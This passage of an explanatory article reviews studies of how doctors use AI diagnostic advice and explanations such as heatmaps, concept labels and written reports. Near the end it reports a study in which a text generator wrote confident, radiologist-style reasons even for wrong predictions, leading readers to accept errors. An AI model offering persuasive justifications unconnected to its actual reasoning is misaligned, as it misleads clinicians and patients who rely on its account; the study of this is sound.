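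Explanations may still be worthwhile if they reduce under-reliance, as in the rib fracture case in Prinster's study. When the AI correctly reported the fracture, 46% of physicians shown a comparison image diagnosed it, compared with 64% of those shown a box. A fracture is easy to overlook, and the box shows where it is.

Gaube's team had found something similar. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts*, marks on the X-ray significantly improved the accuracy of internal and emergency physicians, but the radiologists' small improvement was not significant.

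If an AI is right in 95% of cases, Prinster's figures imply that physicians would be right in 89.3% of cases with boxes and 82.3% with comparison images. That difference is a good reason to choose boxes, but physicians still can't be relied on to catch the AI's errors, because they got only about a quarter of the wrongly advised cases right with either display.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

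A popular remedy is to make doctors commit to an answer before they see the AI's. This forces them to examine the evidence themselves and keeps the advice from shaping their first impression.

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) had 48 participants, 18 of them final-year medical students, each classify 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI. The AI was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the second ten, 50% of the third ten, and none of the last ten. The participants had read that its accuracy was 96%. Half saw the AI's answer first, and the other half gave their own answer first and could then revise it.

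Deciding before seeing the AI's advice didn't help overall. In the last block, where the AI was always wrong, participants who decided first got 52% right and those who saw the advice first got 65%. The unaided answers of those who decided first had not become significantly less accurate over the four blocks, so they must have abandoned correct answers after seeing the AI's. Their confidence in their own answers fell faster than their trust in the AI. Only six of the 48 mentioned afterwards, unprompted, that the AI had become less reliable.

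A real AI is unlikely to fail this completely. The last block also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, which may have confused people. But the glioma study had a similar result. Its neurosurgeons also answered first, and some still changed correct diagnoses to match the AI.

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) compared having a helpful AI go before or after the physician. Seventy physicians worked through written cases with a customised chatbot. They scored 85% when the chatbot went first and 82% when they went first, but the difference was not significant. Physicians with conventional resources scored 75%. The trial didn't plant wrong advice, so it can't show whether either order protects against it.

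### Withholding doubtful predictions

Another option is to hide predictions that are likely to be wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this on 259 clinicians in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, again with cases of acute respiratory failure. When the software withheld a prediction for one of the three diseases, it displayed a message saying the model "defers to you". The table covers only the predictions that the software had flagged as harmful.

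| | No AI | Wrong prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment decisions that were correct | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions prevented the extra unneeded treatments but not the missed treatments. Clinicians had to confirm that a withheld prediction gave no information about the patient, yet they behaved as if it meant the disease was absent. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that the predictions still shown for other diseases may also have distracted the clinicians. For acute respiratory failure, failing to treat may be more harmful than treating unnecessarily.

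The test also favored the method because the researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide. The software therefore withheld every wrong prediction and only a few correct ones. In a hospital, the software would have to estimate which predictions were wrong without knowing the diagnosis, and physicians would see some wrong ones.

### Adding a second source

The most promising result comes from a trial that gave physicians evidence from outside the model. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training worked on six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the recommendations. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating with a traffic light. Each rating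 was an average from three language models of different families.

These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). They received the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so the trial can't show which helped. The traffic light seems more likely to have helped, because it can turn red when the advice for a particular patient is wrong, while the benchmark figure is the same for every patient.

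The traffic light may work less well in practice than it did in the test, because a researcher inserted the errors into ChatGPT's answers. Three other models can probably detect an inserted error, but they may also make the mistakes ChatGPT makes by itself, and then the light would stay green.

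## What professionals say they cannot act on

Professionals who look closely at heatmaps often report that they get nothing as definite from them as a red traffic light, which gives a physician a reason to doubt a particular recommendation. These opinions don't show how well the professionals would work with a heatmap, but they help explain why so many doctors in the earlier experiments saw one and didn't change their decision.

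### A model for muscle scans

Distal myopathy is a group of genetic diseases of the skeletal muscles. Diseased muscle looks bright on an MRI scan because fat has replaced the tissue or fluid has collected in it. Each image usually shows this in only one or two muscle groups, and on some scans blood vessels and joint fluid look bright too. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy*, Abbaspour Onari, Magister and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 1,371 MRI images, 584 of which showed disease, and asked seven radiologists to judge its heatmaps.

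The model joins two networks. ResNet50 processes the whole image and summarises it in a grid of 7 by 7 cells. BagNet33 processes small patches and produces a finer grid of 14 by 14. A component called an attention gate then gives each of the 196 cells in the finer grid a weight:

αᵢ = σ(ψ · ReLU(Wₓxᵢ + W_g g + b) + b′)

Here xᵢ stands for the patch features in cell i, and g for the whole-image features. Training sets the other numbers (Wₓ, W_g, ψ, b and b′), and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The model multiplies the features in each cell by the cell's weight, so a feature value of 10 becomes 9 if the weight is 0.9 and 1 if it is 0.1. The heatmap shows the weighted features, enlarged to the size of the scan.

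On patients it had not seen in training, the model classified 94.8% of images correctly, compared with 93.6% for ResNet50 alone. Accuracy varied by four or five points between test rounds, so the gate's lead may be due to chance.

### Scoring the heatmaps

A senior radiologist had outlined the diseased muscle in only five of the images. Abbaspour Onari and colleagues compared the heatmaps with these outlines using two scores, where K is the number of pixels inside the outline:

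relevance mass = heatmap values inside the outline / all heatmap values

relevance rank = how many of the K brightest pixels lie inside the outline / K

Suppose the diseased muscle covers 1,000 pixels of a 50,000-pixel scan. If 30% of the heatmap's total value falls on the muscle, the relevance mass is 0.30. If 390 of the heatmap's 1,000 brightest pixels are on the muscle, the relevance rank is 0.39. A uniform heatmap would have a relevance mass of 0.02, because the muscle fills 2% of the scan.

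The real averages were 0.30 and 0.39. If the outlines were as small as in this example, the heatmaps would be far better than uniform colour, but most of the colour would still lie outside the disease. The table also gives the radiologists' comments in condensed form.

| Image | Relevance mass | Relevance rank | What radiologists liked | What they criticised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.21 | "Fairly useful" | Only edges marked, confusing colours |
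| 2 | 0.16 | 0.44 | "Makes some sense" | Too broad, emphasis in the wrong place |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.43 | "Fairly useful" | Bias to one side, incomplete |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.06 | Covers the whole region of interest | Extends beyond the chest, unreliable contrast |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.81 | Separates healthy from diseased muscle | Extra highlights, incomplete |

Without image 5, the mean relevance mass drops to only 0.17. Yet even the heatmap for image 5 drew complaints, perhaps partly because of the reference outline. The seven radiologists also outlined the disease themselves, and their outlines differed too much for any heatmap to satisfy all seven. When Abbaspour Onari and colleagues scored the heatmap for image 5 against those outlines, its relevance mass ranged from 0 to 0.84.

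The radiologists' outlines had a relevance mass of 0.48 to 0.97 when compared with the senior radiologist's. On relevance rank, the heatmaps scored higher than five of the seven radiologists, which the study counts in the method's favour. But relevance rank depends on the brightest pixels, and an outline has none, so a radiologist who correctly marks only a quarter of the diseased area can hardly score much above 0.25. One of the seven scored 0.97 on mass and 0.25 on rank, which suggests a small, accurate outline.

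Another test needed no outlines. The researchers blurred each scan step by step, once starting with the brightest parts of the heatmap and once with the darkest, and tracked the model's probability for the class:

degradation score = average of (probability with darkest parts blurred first − probability with brightest parts blurred first)

If the probability averages 0.9 in one run and 0.5 in the other, the score is 0.4. For the muscle scans, the average score was 0.002. Scores for individual scans ranged from about −0.8 to 0.7, but on average, which parts the researchers blurred first made almost no difference. This may be because the final classifier also receives features from both networks without the gate's weights, so it can use information that the heatmap leaves out.

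### Five complaints and a verdict

Most of the seven radiologists were residents or clinical researchers, and all had used AI decision support before. They objected to highlights that were "very broad and generic" and to bright regions outside the muscles. Some heatmaps highlighted one side of the body more than the other where the radiologists expected symmetry, and others left out part of the relevant tissue.

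The colours also confused radiologists. Some praised heatmaps for marking the healthier muscle, because this helped them recognise the diseased part. Others complained that a heatmap covered only some of the healthy tissue. These comments make sense only if some viewers took bright colour to mean health, although it would usually be read as disease. Ophthalmologists may have faced a similar ambiguity when a heatmap coloured a healthy eye.

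None of the seven agreed that the heatmaps avoided irrelevant areas. Five said they distrusted the model, and the other two tended to distrust it.

The radiologists' verdict was harsh for a model that was right about 95% of the time. Judging by the blurring test, the heatmaps had little to do with how the model reached its answers, so the radiologists may have rejected a good model because of misleading heatmaps. The study recorded their opinions of five heatmaps but didn't have them diagnose patients with and without the model, so it can't show whether their distrust would have helped or harmed anyone.

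### A place but no finding

A more precise method might resolve several of these complaints. Abbaspour Onari and colleagues cite earlier tests in which layer-wise relevance propagation marked objects more exactly than coarser heatmaps did. But radiologists can often see bright muscle unaided, and even a heatmap that covered the diseased muscle perfectly would not show them whether the model had responded to fat, fluid or the muscle's shape.

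*Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, gives a similar example from mammography. A heatmap may correctly mark a breast lesion that the radiologist has already found, but give no information about risk factors, the diagnosis or what to do next.

In *Exploring Radiologists' Expectations of Explainable Machine Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis*, Ketabi, Wagner and colleagues (2026) surveyed 26 radiologists and 20 trainees. Forty-four of the 46 said they explain their diagnoses to colleagues by pointing to important imaging features. When asked what would make a model explainable, 86% of the senior radiologists and 70% of the residents chose a focus on relevant features.

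Most also wanted heatmaps (79% and 65%), so they see some value in location. But 86% of the senior radiologists also wanted the model to use standard reporting terms, such as the BI-RADS categories for breast images, while no residents chose this option. The senior group had only about 14 people, but a gap this large is still strange, and the residents may have understood the question differently.

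*A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) compared ways of supplying the missing finding. Its 33 participants, five of them medical students, rated explanations of chest X-ray diagnoses from 1 to 5. Some explanations marked a place on the image, others offered a written report or a conversation with a chatbot, and some did both.

| | Understandable | Complete | Speeds up diagnosis | Usable in practice |
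|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | 2.73 | 2.03 | 2.06 | 2.42 |
| No explanation | 3.24 | 1.85 | 2.64 | 2.64 |
| Chatbot | 3.67 | 2.76 | 2.73 | 2.76 |
| Report | 3.70 | 3.24 | 3.06 | 3.36 |
| Bounding box | 3.67 | 2.91 | 3.36 | 3.55 |
| Bounding box and report | 4.18 | 3.91 | 3.82 | 3.88 |

Participants rated heatmaps lower than no explanation on every measure except completeness. They preferred a bounding box, which also marks only a location but has a clear edge and looks like something a colleague might draw. Adding a report to the box raised all four ratings, completeness the most. Adding a report to a heatmap raised its ratings for completeness and use in practice by similar amounts, to 2.91 and 2.88, but the report scored higher on both without the heatmap.

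A written report also gives the doctor something to check. One example in the paper shows the diagnosis "atelectasis" (collapsed lung tissue) above a report that describes a small pneumothorax and otherwise clear lungs. A doctor who reads both will notice that they don't match, whereas a bright patch on the lung would fit either diagnosis.

The participants may not represent the people who would use such a system most. Only 12% worked in radiology, and 63% said they had no experience with AI-based diagnosis.

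### Nothing against the other diagnosis

Explanations should matter most when the doctor and the model disagree. In the survey by Ketabi and colleagues, 16 residents and 10 senior radiologists said they would study the model's explanation in that case, and only three participants said they wouldn't trust the model's diagnosis at all.

Suppose a model gives a patient a 55% probability of pneumonia and a 40% probability of heart failure, but the doctor already suspects heart failure. The doctor wants to know what made the model score pneumonia higher. Both diseases can cloud the lower lungs, so the heatmaps for the two diagnoses may be bright in the same place. A developer could compute a heatmap for the difference between the two scores, which would narrow down the location but still wouldn't identify the evidence.

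A counterfactual explanation comes closer to something professionals can act on, because it shows how the image would have to change for the model to give a different answer, for example by removing a shadow from one lung. Ud Din and colleagues describe an experiment with 118 participants in which counterfactual images scored higher than both LIME and layer-wise relevance propagation on understanding, trust and satisfaction. They treat this as the strongest evidence for explanations based on examples. But the participants were not medical experts, and these ratings don't show whether anyone diagnosed more accurately.

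Radiologists seem less enthusiastic about counterfactuals. In a survey by Ketabi and colleagues, 33% chose them, fewer than chose any other kind of explanation. Half of the participants had little experience with machine learning, so some may not have known what a counterfactual would look like on a screen.

Another approach presents arguments for and against a diagnosis. Ud Din and colleagues report that this improved diagnostic accuracy and helped clinicians match their trust to the AI's reliability. The study had ten clinicians, so the result needs repeating.

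### No measure of certainty

A heatmap can look equally vivid whether the model is 55% or 99% sure. Radiologists need to know how sure the model is, partly because they have to convey their own certainty in their reports. Ketabi and colleagues found that this need was one of the main reasons for wanting an explainable model. To evaluate an output, participants would look first at the model's performance on the task, then at its confidence, and only then at how well the explanation highlights relevant features.

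Researchers have rarely studied explanations that convey uncertainty. Of the 51 studies that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed, only two tested them, while 37 tested heatmaps or other attribution methods. Ketabi and colleagues acknowledge that their questionnaire didn't offer the model's confidence as a main form of explanation.

A confidence figure is useful only if it is calibrated, so that predictions made with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Users must also take it in alongside everything else on the screen. In a breast cancer study, 28 clinicians saw confidence scores, then maps of the tumour's location, and then more elaborate maps that included confidence. As the explanations became more detailed, the clinicians diagnosed less accurately than they had with the simplest AI display and found the explanations harder to understand.

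### No action that follows

For *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026) interviewed nine doctors and five teachers about imaginary AI systems. The doctors had to choose a drug dose using a mock patient record, and the teachers had to place students in computer-science courses. The researchers sorted the interviews into 12 kinds of information and 60 actions that people would take with that information. They didn't test heatmaps.

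Much of the information professionals wanted came from outside the model, so even an accurate heatmap could not supply it. They most often asked for sources they already trusted, such as medical guidelines or teaching standards. Doctors also wanted to know why a colleague had rejected a recommendation, what a drug would cost the patient, and which alternatives would suit someone who had not tolerated the first choice.

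Mansi and colleagues count mental changes, such as understanding the model better or trusting it more, as actions. These made up about 2,190 of the 2,660 instances they recorded, or 82%. Only 270 were actions in the outside world, such as calling a pharmacist, and 200 were interactions with the system.

The broad definition has some merit, because people need to understand something before they act on it. But if trusting the model more counts as an action, a misleading explanation can be actionable too. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) defines an action more strictly, as a decision that people would not have made without the explanation and that serves some goal beyond explaining the model. By that standard, the heatmaps in the glioma study were rarely actionable, because they changed few of the neurosurgeons' answers.

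### No time

Participants in the survey by Ketabi and colleagues wanted AI mainly to save them time by helping to manage their workload, taking over tedious tasks and flagging urgent cases. Very few wanted help with rare or difficult diagnoses, where a doctor might be willing to study an explanation at length. A heatmap that takes effort to interpret can take up the time they hoped to save.

The low speed rating for heatmaps fits this. It was 2.06, significantly below the 2.64 for no explanation, and 42% of the participants strongly disagreed that heatmaps speed up diagnosis. However, nobody timed the participants. When researchers did measure time, the factory workers and radiologists in the Siemens research were no slower with heatmaps, while the ophthalmologists took longer at first and sped up with practice.

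Doctors also need quick answers when something looks wrong. One doctor told Mansi and colleagues that a medical question sent to the system's support staff would need an answer in about 20 minutes. A reply the next day would be of little use for a decision about today's dose.

### What people say and how well they do

Stated needs can be inconsistent. In the survey by Ketabi and colleagues, 42 of the 46 participants called explainability a prerequisite for trust. Yet most also said that an unexplainable model could have a place in their work if it consistently matched radiologists.

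Wagner and Schlippe collected diagnoses as well as ratings. For each kind of explanation, participants saw one correct and one incorrect AI diagnosis. Across all kinds, half of the participants trusted the false diagnoses. Heatmaps led to the most false answers. With the favourite, a bounding box with a report, 32% of answers were false and another 20% were partly false. The results show that people can like an explanation and still make many mistakes with it. They don't establish that heatmaps mislead doctors more than boxes do, because with only two diagnoses for each kind of explanation, a single difficult X-ray could change the ranking.

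Doctors' opinions of heatmaps vary. Ud Din and colleagues include a survey in which 97 clinicians from several specialties rated Grad-CAM heatmaps highly for understanding and trust. In another study, ten radiologists found prostate heatmaps hard to understand and of no clinical use, mainly because the heatmaps marked the wrong locations. The quality of the heatmaps may explain much of the difference.

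The review sorts the results of studies that measured each outcome directly.

| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Perceived usefulness for clinical action | 22 | 20 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Protection against wrong advice | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

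The count of 23 positive results for decisions is too high. It includes the glioma study, where nearly all of the improvement came from the prediction. Studies that didn't test the prediction alone could have the same problem.

The figures for perceived usefulness also conflict with a test in routine care, where 45 emergency physicians received AI predictions with Grad-CAM heatmaps for COVID-19 X-rays. The model was accurate, but the physicians didn't change their diagnoses. Another deployment, across three centres, reported a significant improvement, so the setting and design matter.

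Professionals can be wrong even about how well they understand AI output. When researchers tested 27 ophthalmologists on six kinds of it, the doctors often understood less than they thought. A hospital that asks its staff whether a heatmap is clear may therefore hear "yes" from people who are misreading it.

### How strong the evidence is

Ud Din and colleagues rated only eight of the 51 studies as having a low risk of bias. The median study had ten clinicians. The reviewers automatically rated any study with fewer than ten as high risk, so the myopathy study would have been rated high risk too. Twenty-one studies checked only whether the explanations looked right to a few experts or what clinicians thought of them, without measuring any effect on diagnosis. None followed clinicians over time to see whether they learned when to trust the AI.

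Many papers on explainable AI do not involve users. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) examined 274 papers on healthcare applications in full. It excluded 84 because they had no evaluation with users, and another 39 because the researchers had built an explanation but not evaluated it. Eighty-two papers met all the criteria.

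The pattern extends beyond medicine. Moshkovitz and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model, to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Based on its answers, 77% of the papers proposed a new method and 56% claimed to test faithfulness, but only 11% included a user study. These percentages are approximate, since human readers checked 25 of the answers and agreed with 88%. The sample also excludes conferences on human–computer interaction, where user studies are more common.

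Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Of these, 44.1% said they didn't know how to check the quality of an explanation, and the same share reported trouble explaining the results to end users. Trouble fitting explanations into existing workflows was reported by 38.2%. More than half had chosen a method because it was easy to implement or well documented, while 29.4% had chosen one because of the rigorous research behind it.

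Yet 76.5% found the explanations at least moderately helpful. This may be partly because about half were using explanations to debug models. A developer who spots a suspicious highlight can change the image and run the model again, as the COVID-19 researchers did, but a doctor at a reading station usually can't. However, 23.5% of respondents either hadn't checked whether their explanations were faithful or had assumed they were, so some may have found a misleading explanation helpful. People who had benefited from explanations may also have been more willing to answer the survey.

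### The case for building more methods

Moshkovitz and colleagues want researchers to spend less effort on new methods and more on defining what an explanation is for and testing whether it serves that purpose. They also present counterarguments. If many current methods are misleading, it may be better to discard them and try something else than to build a theory around them. New methods can give practitioners useful insights quickly, while theoretical work may take years. Deep learning itself succeeded this way, as researchers had working methods well before anyone could explain them.

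Their answer to the last argument is that deep learning had a clear measure of progress, because developers could see error rates fall on the same benchmark from year to year. Explanation methods have no agreed equivalent, so a researcher can't easily tell whether a change is an improvement. Faithfulness tests give conflicting results on benchmark images, which supports this reply.

Better calculations might correct a heatmap that is too broad or marks the wrong muscle. But a doctor who lacks a named finding, a reason against another diagnosis or a measure of certainty needs a new kind of explanation. The doctors' complaints suggest that developing new methods is worthwhile when it starts from such a need and ends with a test of whether doctors make better decisions with the explanation than with the prediction alone.

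Orgad and colleagues also defend exploratory research, because nobody can predict which technique will later prove useful. But they worry that researchers have little reason to attempt practical problems. Researchers can publish a novel method without demonstrating an application, while reviewers may dismiss practical work as "merely engineering". Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submitted papers were judged insufficiently actionable by at least one reviewer.

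That figure shows that reviewers noticed the problem, but not that incentives caused it. Incentives are a plausible cause, though, because reader studies take more work. A researcher can compute a faithfulness score on a public dataset without recruiting anyone, whereas a reader study needs clinicians, cases with reliable diagnoses and a comparison group.

Developers also tend to publish outside the journals meant for the professionals they want to help. Only 12 of the 51 studies in the review by Ud Din and colleagues appeared in journals aimed mainly at practising clinicians, even though health professionals evaluated an explanation in all 51.

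## Skin cancer and X-ray reading: explanations in professional terms

Dermatologists have names for features that a heatmap can only highlight. To tell a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) from a nevus (a harmless mole), they check the spot through a lit magnifying lens for features such as grey patterns or black dots near the edge. An explanation that uses these terms is called concept-based. *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools*, a systematic review, found 26 papers on explanations for skin-cancer models. Seventeen used images, and only about eight used text with concepts familiar to dermatologists.

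*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that names the features it detects and outlines them on the photograph.

### Turning dermatologists' criteria into training data

The team listed ten criteria for melanoma and eight for nevi. Fourteen dermatologists used the list to label 3,611 photographs of 1,981 lesions, all with a diagnosis confirmed by biopsy. They chose the criteria that fitted each photograph and outlined where they saw them. At least two dermatologists labelled each lesion, and the team kept all the criteria they chose, even when they disagreed.

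The dermatologists knew each diagnosis in advance. This kept misdiagnoses out of the labels, but someone who knows that a lesion is a melanoma may see a grey pattern they would otherwise have missed. One of the nevus criteria was "melanoma simulator", apparently meant for moles that look like melanomas, which seems hard to apply without knowing the diagnosis. One dermatologist chose it for most of the nevi, and it became the model's most common reason for calling a lesion a nevus. Many of the clinicians who later tested the model disagreed with it.

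The network outputs criteria, and the software reports a melanoma if the network detects at least two melanoma criteria. Training penalised both wrong criteria and misplaced heatmaps:

loss = criteria error + 10 × region error

region error = 1 − 2 × overlap / (heatmap area + marked area)

Suppose the Grad-CAM heatmap for "grey patterns" covers 100 pixels, the dermatologists marked 200, and 75 pixels lie in both. The region error is then 1 − 150/300 = 0.5. (The real calculation uses the heatmap's graded values instead of a simple area.)

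On new lesions the model had a balanced accuracy of 81%, compared with 80% for an ordinary classifier of the same design, so naming the criteria did not reduce accuracy. Its Grad-CAM values were about 36 times higher inside the lesion than outside, compared with four times for the ordinary classifier. Chanda and colleagues take this as evidence that their model relies less on shortcuts, but the evidence is weak because training directly rewarded heatmaps that stayed on the marked regions.

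The dermatologists who advised the team complained that a coloured heatmap hid the lesion, so the final display showed a thin outline with the name of the criterion and a note on whether the evidence for it was strong or weak.

### Three rounds with the same lesions

The reader study included 116 clinicians, nearly all dermatologists. In the first phase they diagnosed 15 photographs without AI, chose criteria from the list and marked them on the image. At least two weeks later they saw the same photographs with the model's diagnosis, and after another break, with both the diagnosis and the explanation. Nobody told them that the lesions were the same.

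| | No AI | Prediction | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the model | – | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the model was wrong | – | 63.0% | 67.9% |
| Confidence in own diagnosis (1–10) | – | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Trust in the model's diagnosis (1–10) | – | 6.7 | 7.0 |

The prediction improved accuracy by about six points, and the explanation added less than one (P = 0.34). Agreement with wrong diagnoses rose by about five points, which may reflect greater over-reliance, but the rise wasn't statistically significant (95% confidence interval −1.2 to 10.9).

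Chanda and colleagues report that the explanation raised confidence by 12% and trust by 18%. The averages in the last two rows of the table, calculated from the paper's subgroup figures, rose by only about a quarter of a point, or 3.5%. The larger figures probably come from averaging the percentage changes for individual images. This way, a rise from 2 to 4 counts as +100% and a fall from 4 to 2 as −50%, so two changes that cancel out appear as an average gain of 25%.

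Showing the model's uncertainty had little effect on how much clinicians trusted the diagnosis (6.96 when the display showed weak evidence and 6.95 when it showed strong evidence).

The explanation most helped clinicians who took part in scientific discussions about dermoscopy, the name for this kind of examination. Those who rarely practised it had done best with the prediction alone, and their accuracy fell the most when they also saw the explanation. The correlation with experience was weak (0.2), but it makes sense that professional terms mainly help people who use them.

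Even specialists often choose different terms for the same lesion. The average overlap between two clinicians was 0.28, where 1 means identical choices. Two clinicians would score about that if one picked three criteria, the other picked four, and they shared one. The model's overlap with the clinicians was 0.27, about the same as their overlap with one another.

### Following the dermatologists' eyes

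Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, repeated the last two phases with 76 dermatologists and tracked their eye movements. Each dermatologist diagnosed 16 photographs, half of them melanomas. Balanced accuracy was 79.9% with the prediction alone and 82.7% with the explanation added (P = 0.013), or about half a photograph more diagnosed correctly per dermatologist. Thirty-four dermatologists improved and 20 got worse.

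The team suggests that the explanation helped this time because the new model was more accurate, the display showed only the explanation the model was most confident about, and participants didn't have to rate their trust and confidence. But the explanation again came in the last round, so practice could account for some of the gain. Chanda and colleagues argue that doctors rarely remember individual medical images, so participants are less likely to have recognised the lesions. Participants could still have become better at the task or more used to the model.

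The eye tracker counted fixations, the brief moments when the gaze rests on one point. With the prediction alone, dermatologists made 14.2 fixations per photograph when they agreed with the model and 19.6 when they disagreed. With the explanation, they made 16.7 and 22.7. They looked harder when they disagreed, by a similar amount in both rounds. The additional fixations with the explanation may only reflect that there was more on the screen to look at. When the model was wrong, the team found no significant difference in fixations between the two rounds, so there is no sign that the explanation led dermatologists to look more closely at the model's mistakes.

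### Naming a criterion without using it

In the 2024 model, the named criteria determine the diagnosis, because the software can't report a melanoma unless the network has detected two of these criteria. But the network may detect a criterion by the wrong cue. Suppose the labels list grey patterns for 80% of the melanomas and hardly any of the nevi. A network that recognises melanomas by the surgeon's pen marks around them could output "grey patterns" whenever it detects those marks and be right for 80% of the melanomas. The dermatologist would then read a valid medical reason that had nothing to do with how the network reached its answer.

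The link between the criteria and the diagnosis is weaker still in the 2025 model. Its developers wanted to train on photographs that had no criteria labels, so they gave the network two outputs, one for the diagnosis and one for the criteria. Both use the same internal features, but the software doesn't calculate the diagnosis from the criteria, so deleting the criteria output from the finished model wouldn't change any diagnosis.

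In 2024 the team ran a pixel-removal test, which shows whether the marked region affects the model's output but not whether the model responded to the grey pattern in it. A more direct test would be to remove only the grey pattern from the photograph and run the model again, much as researchers swapped the markers on COVID-19 X-rays.

### Starting from the network's own features

Chanda's team chose the vocabulary first and trained the network to use it. They acknowledge that this may stop the network from learning patterns that dermatologists don't know about. Concept relevance propagation instead starts with a trained network and separates the contributions of its internal features. People then have to work out what those features mean.

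The method, introduced in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022), extends layer-wise relevance propagation by adding a switch to its rule for dividing up a score:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ δⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₘ zₘⱼ) Rⱼ

As before, zᵢⱼ is the contribution of unit i to unit j in the layer above, and R is relevance. In the layer under study, δⱼ is 1 for units in the chosen feature map and 0 for all others. Everywhere else it is 1. The procedure has five steps:

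1. Run the network on an image and pick the score to explain.
2. Pass the relevance back to the layer under study and add it up for each feature map.
3. Keep the relevance of one feature map and set the rest to zero.
4. Pass what remains down to the pixels, which gives a heatmap for that feature map alone.
5. Look at images in which the feature map contributes strongly, and name what they have in common.

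Suppose a melanoma score of 10 comes from two feature maps, and the image has three regions:

| | Grey area | Border of the lesion | Ruler | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature map 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Feature map 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Ordinary heatmap | 4 | 3 | 3 | 10 |

The ordinary heatmap marks all three regions about equally. The separate heatmaps show that feature map 1 responds to the lesion, while feature map 2 responds mostly to the ruler and supplies 40% of the score. A developer would want to investigate feature map 2 because, unlike a criterion from a separate output, it was used to calculate the score.

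The fifth step is laborious. DenseNet121, a common choice for chest X-rays, has 1,024 feature maps in its last convolutional layer. If an expert needed five minutes for each, naming them would take 85 hours, and the work would have to be repeated for the next version of the model. The expert may also pick the wrong name, or find that a feature map responds to several unrelated things. The paper assumes for simplicity that each feature map corresponds to exactly one concept. The method also relies on the same assumptions as layer-wise relevance propagation, which it builds on.

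### Written explanations of X-ray advice

A language model can produce a fluent explanation without anyone having to name its features. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such explanations help people read chest X-rays. The 85 participants were doctors and medical students trained to read X-rays but not specialist radiologists.

Each participant read 80 X-rays. For 20 X-rays, they saw only the AI's advice, which was a single finding such as "pneumonia". For the other 60, they also saw a Grad-CAM heatmap, a written explanation or both, with 20 X-rays for each option. They then judged whether the finding was present. The researchers chose the cases so that the advice was right 70% of the time.

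The network first predicted the finding. A text generator trained on sentences from real radiology reports then wrote an explanation to go with the prediction. When the prediction was wrong, the generator still produced reasons for it in the style of a radiologist.

Three radiologists judged whether the advice was right and rated the factual correctness of each explanation from 1 to 7. An explanation for wrong advice can still be mostly correct, for example if it accurately describes a shadow that could indicate pneumonia but has another cause. Splitting the explanations at the midpoint of the ratings gives four combinations:

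| | Advice wrong | Advice right |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation less correct | Revealing: the reader may notice the error | Confusing: the reader may doubt good advice |
| Explanation more correct | Misleading: the reader may accept the error | Convincing: the reader may accept good advice |

Over all cases, accuracy didn't differ significantly between the four displays. But when the advice was wrong, participants were 6.2 percentage points less accurate with text than with a heatmap, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both. Misleading text made them about 10% more likely to agree with the wrong advice than if they had seen no explanation. The same readiness to agree helped them when the advice was right but the explanation was poor, and they were then 6.6 points more accurate with text than with a heatmap.

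In the revealing and convincing cases, where the explanation and the advice were both good or both bad, participants did best with text and heatmaps combined. Their estimated accuracy was about 84%, compared with 79% for heatmaps alone, 77% for no explanation and 76.5% for text alone. In the other two combinations, where one was good and the other bad, heatmaps lowered accuracy by 4.9 percentage points compared with no explanation. Some of the study's results lost significance after Kayser and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons, but the advantage of combining text and heatmaps in the revealing and convincing cases remained.

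A hospital can't use that advantage directly. To show only explanations that match the advice, it would have to know in advance which advice was wrong, and then it wouldn't need the explanations. Doctors would see all four combinations mixed together, and in that mix no display was significantly better than the prediction alone.

On average, participants ranked the text explanations first and heatmaps last, below no explanation. They estimated that the model with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the model with text, although the same network had made all the predictions. Kayser and colleagues suggest that people trust the text too much because it sounds human and confident.

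### Step-by-step reasoning from a language model

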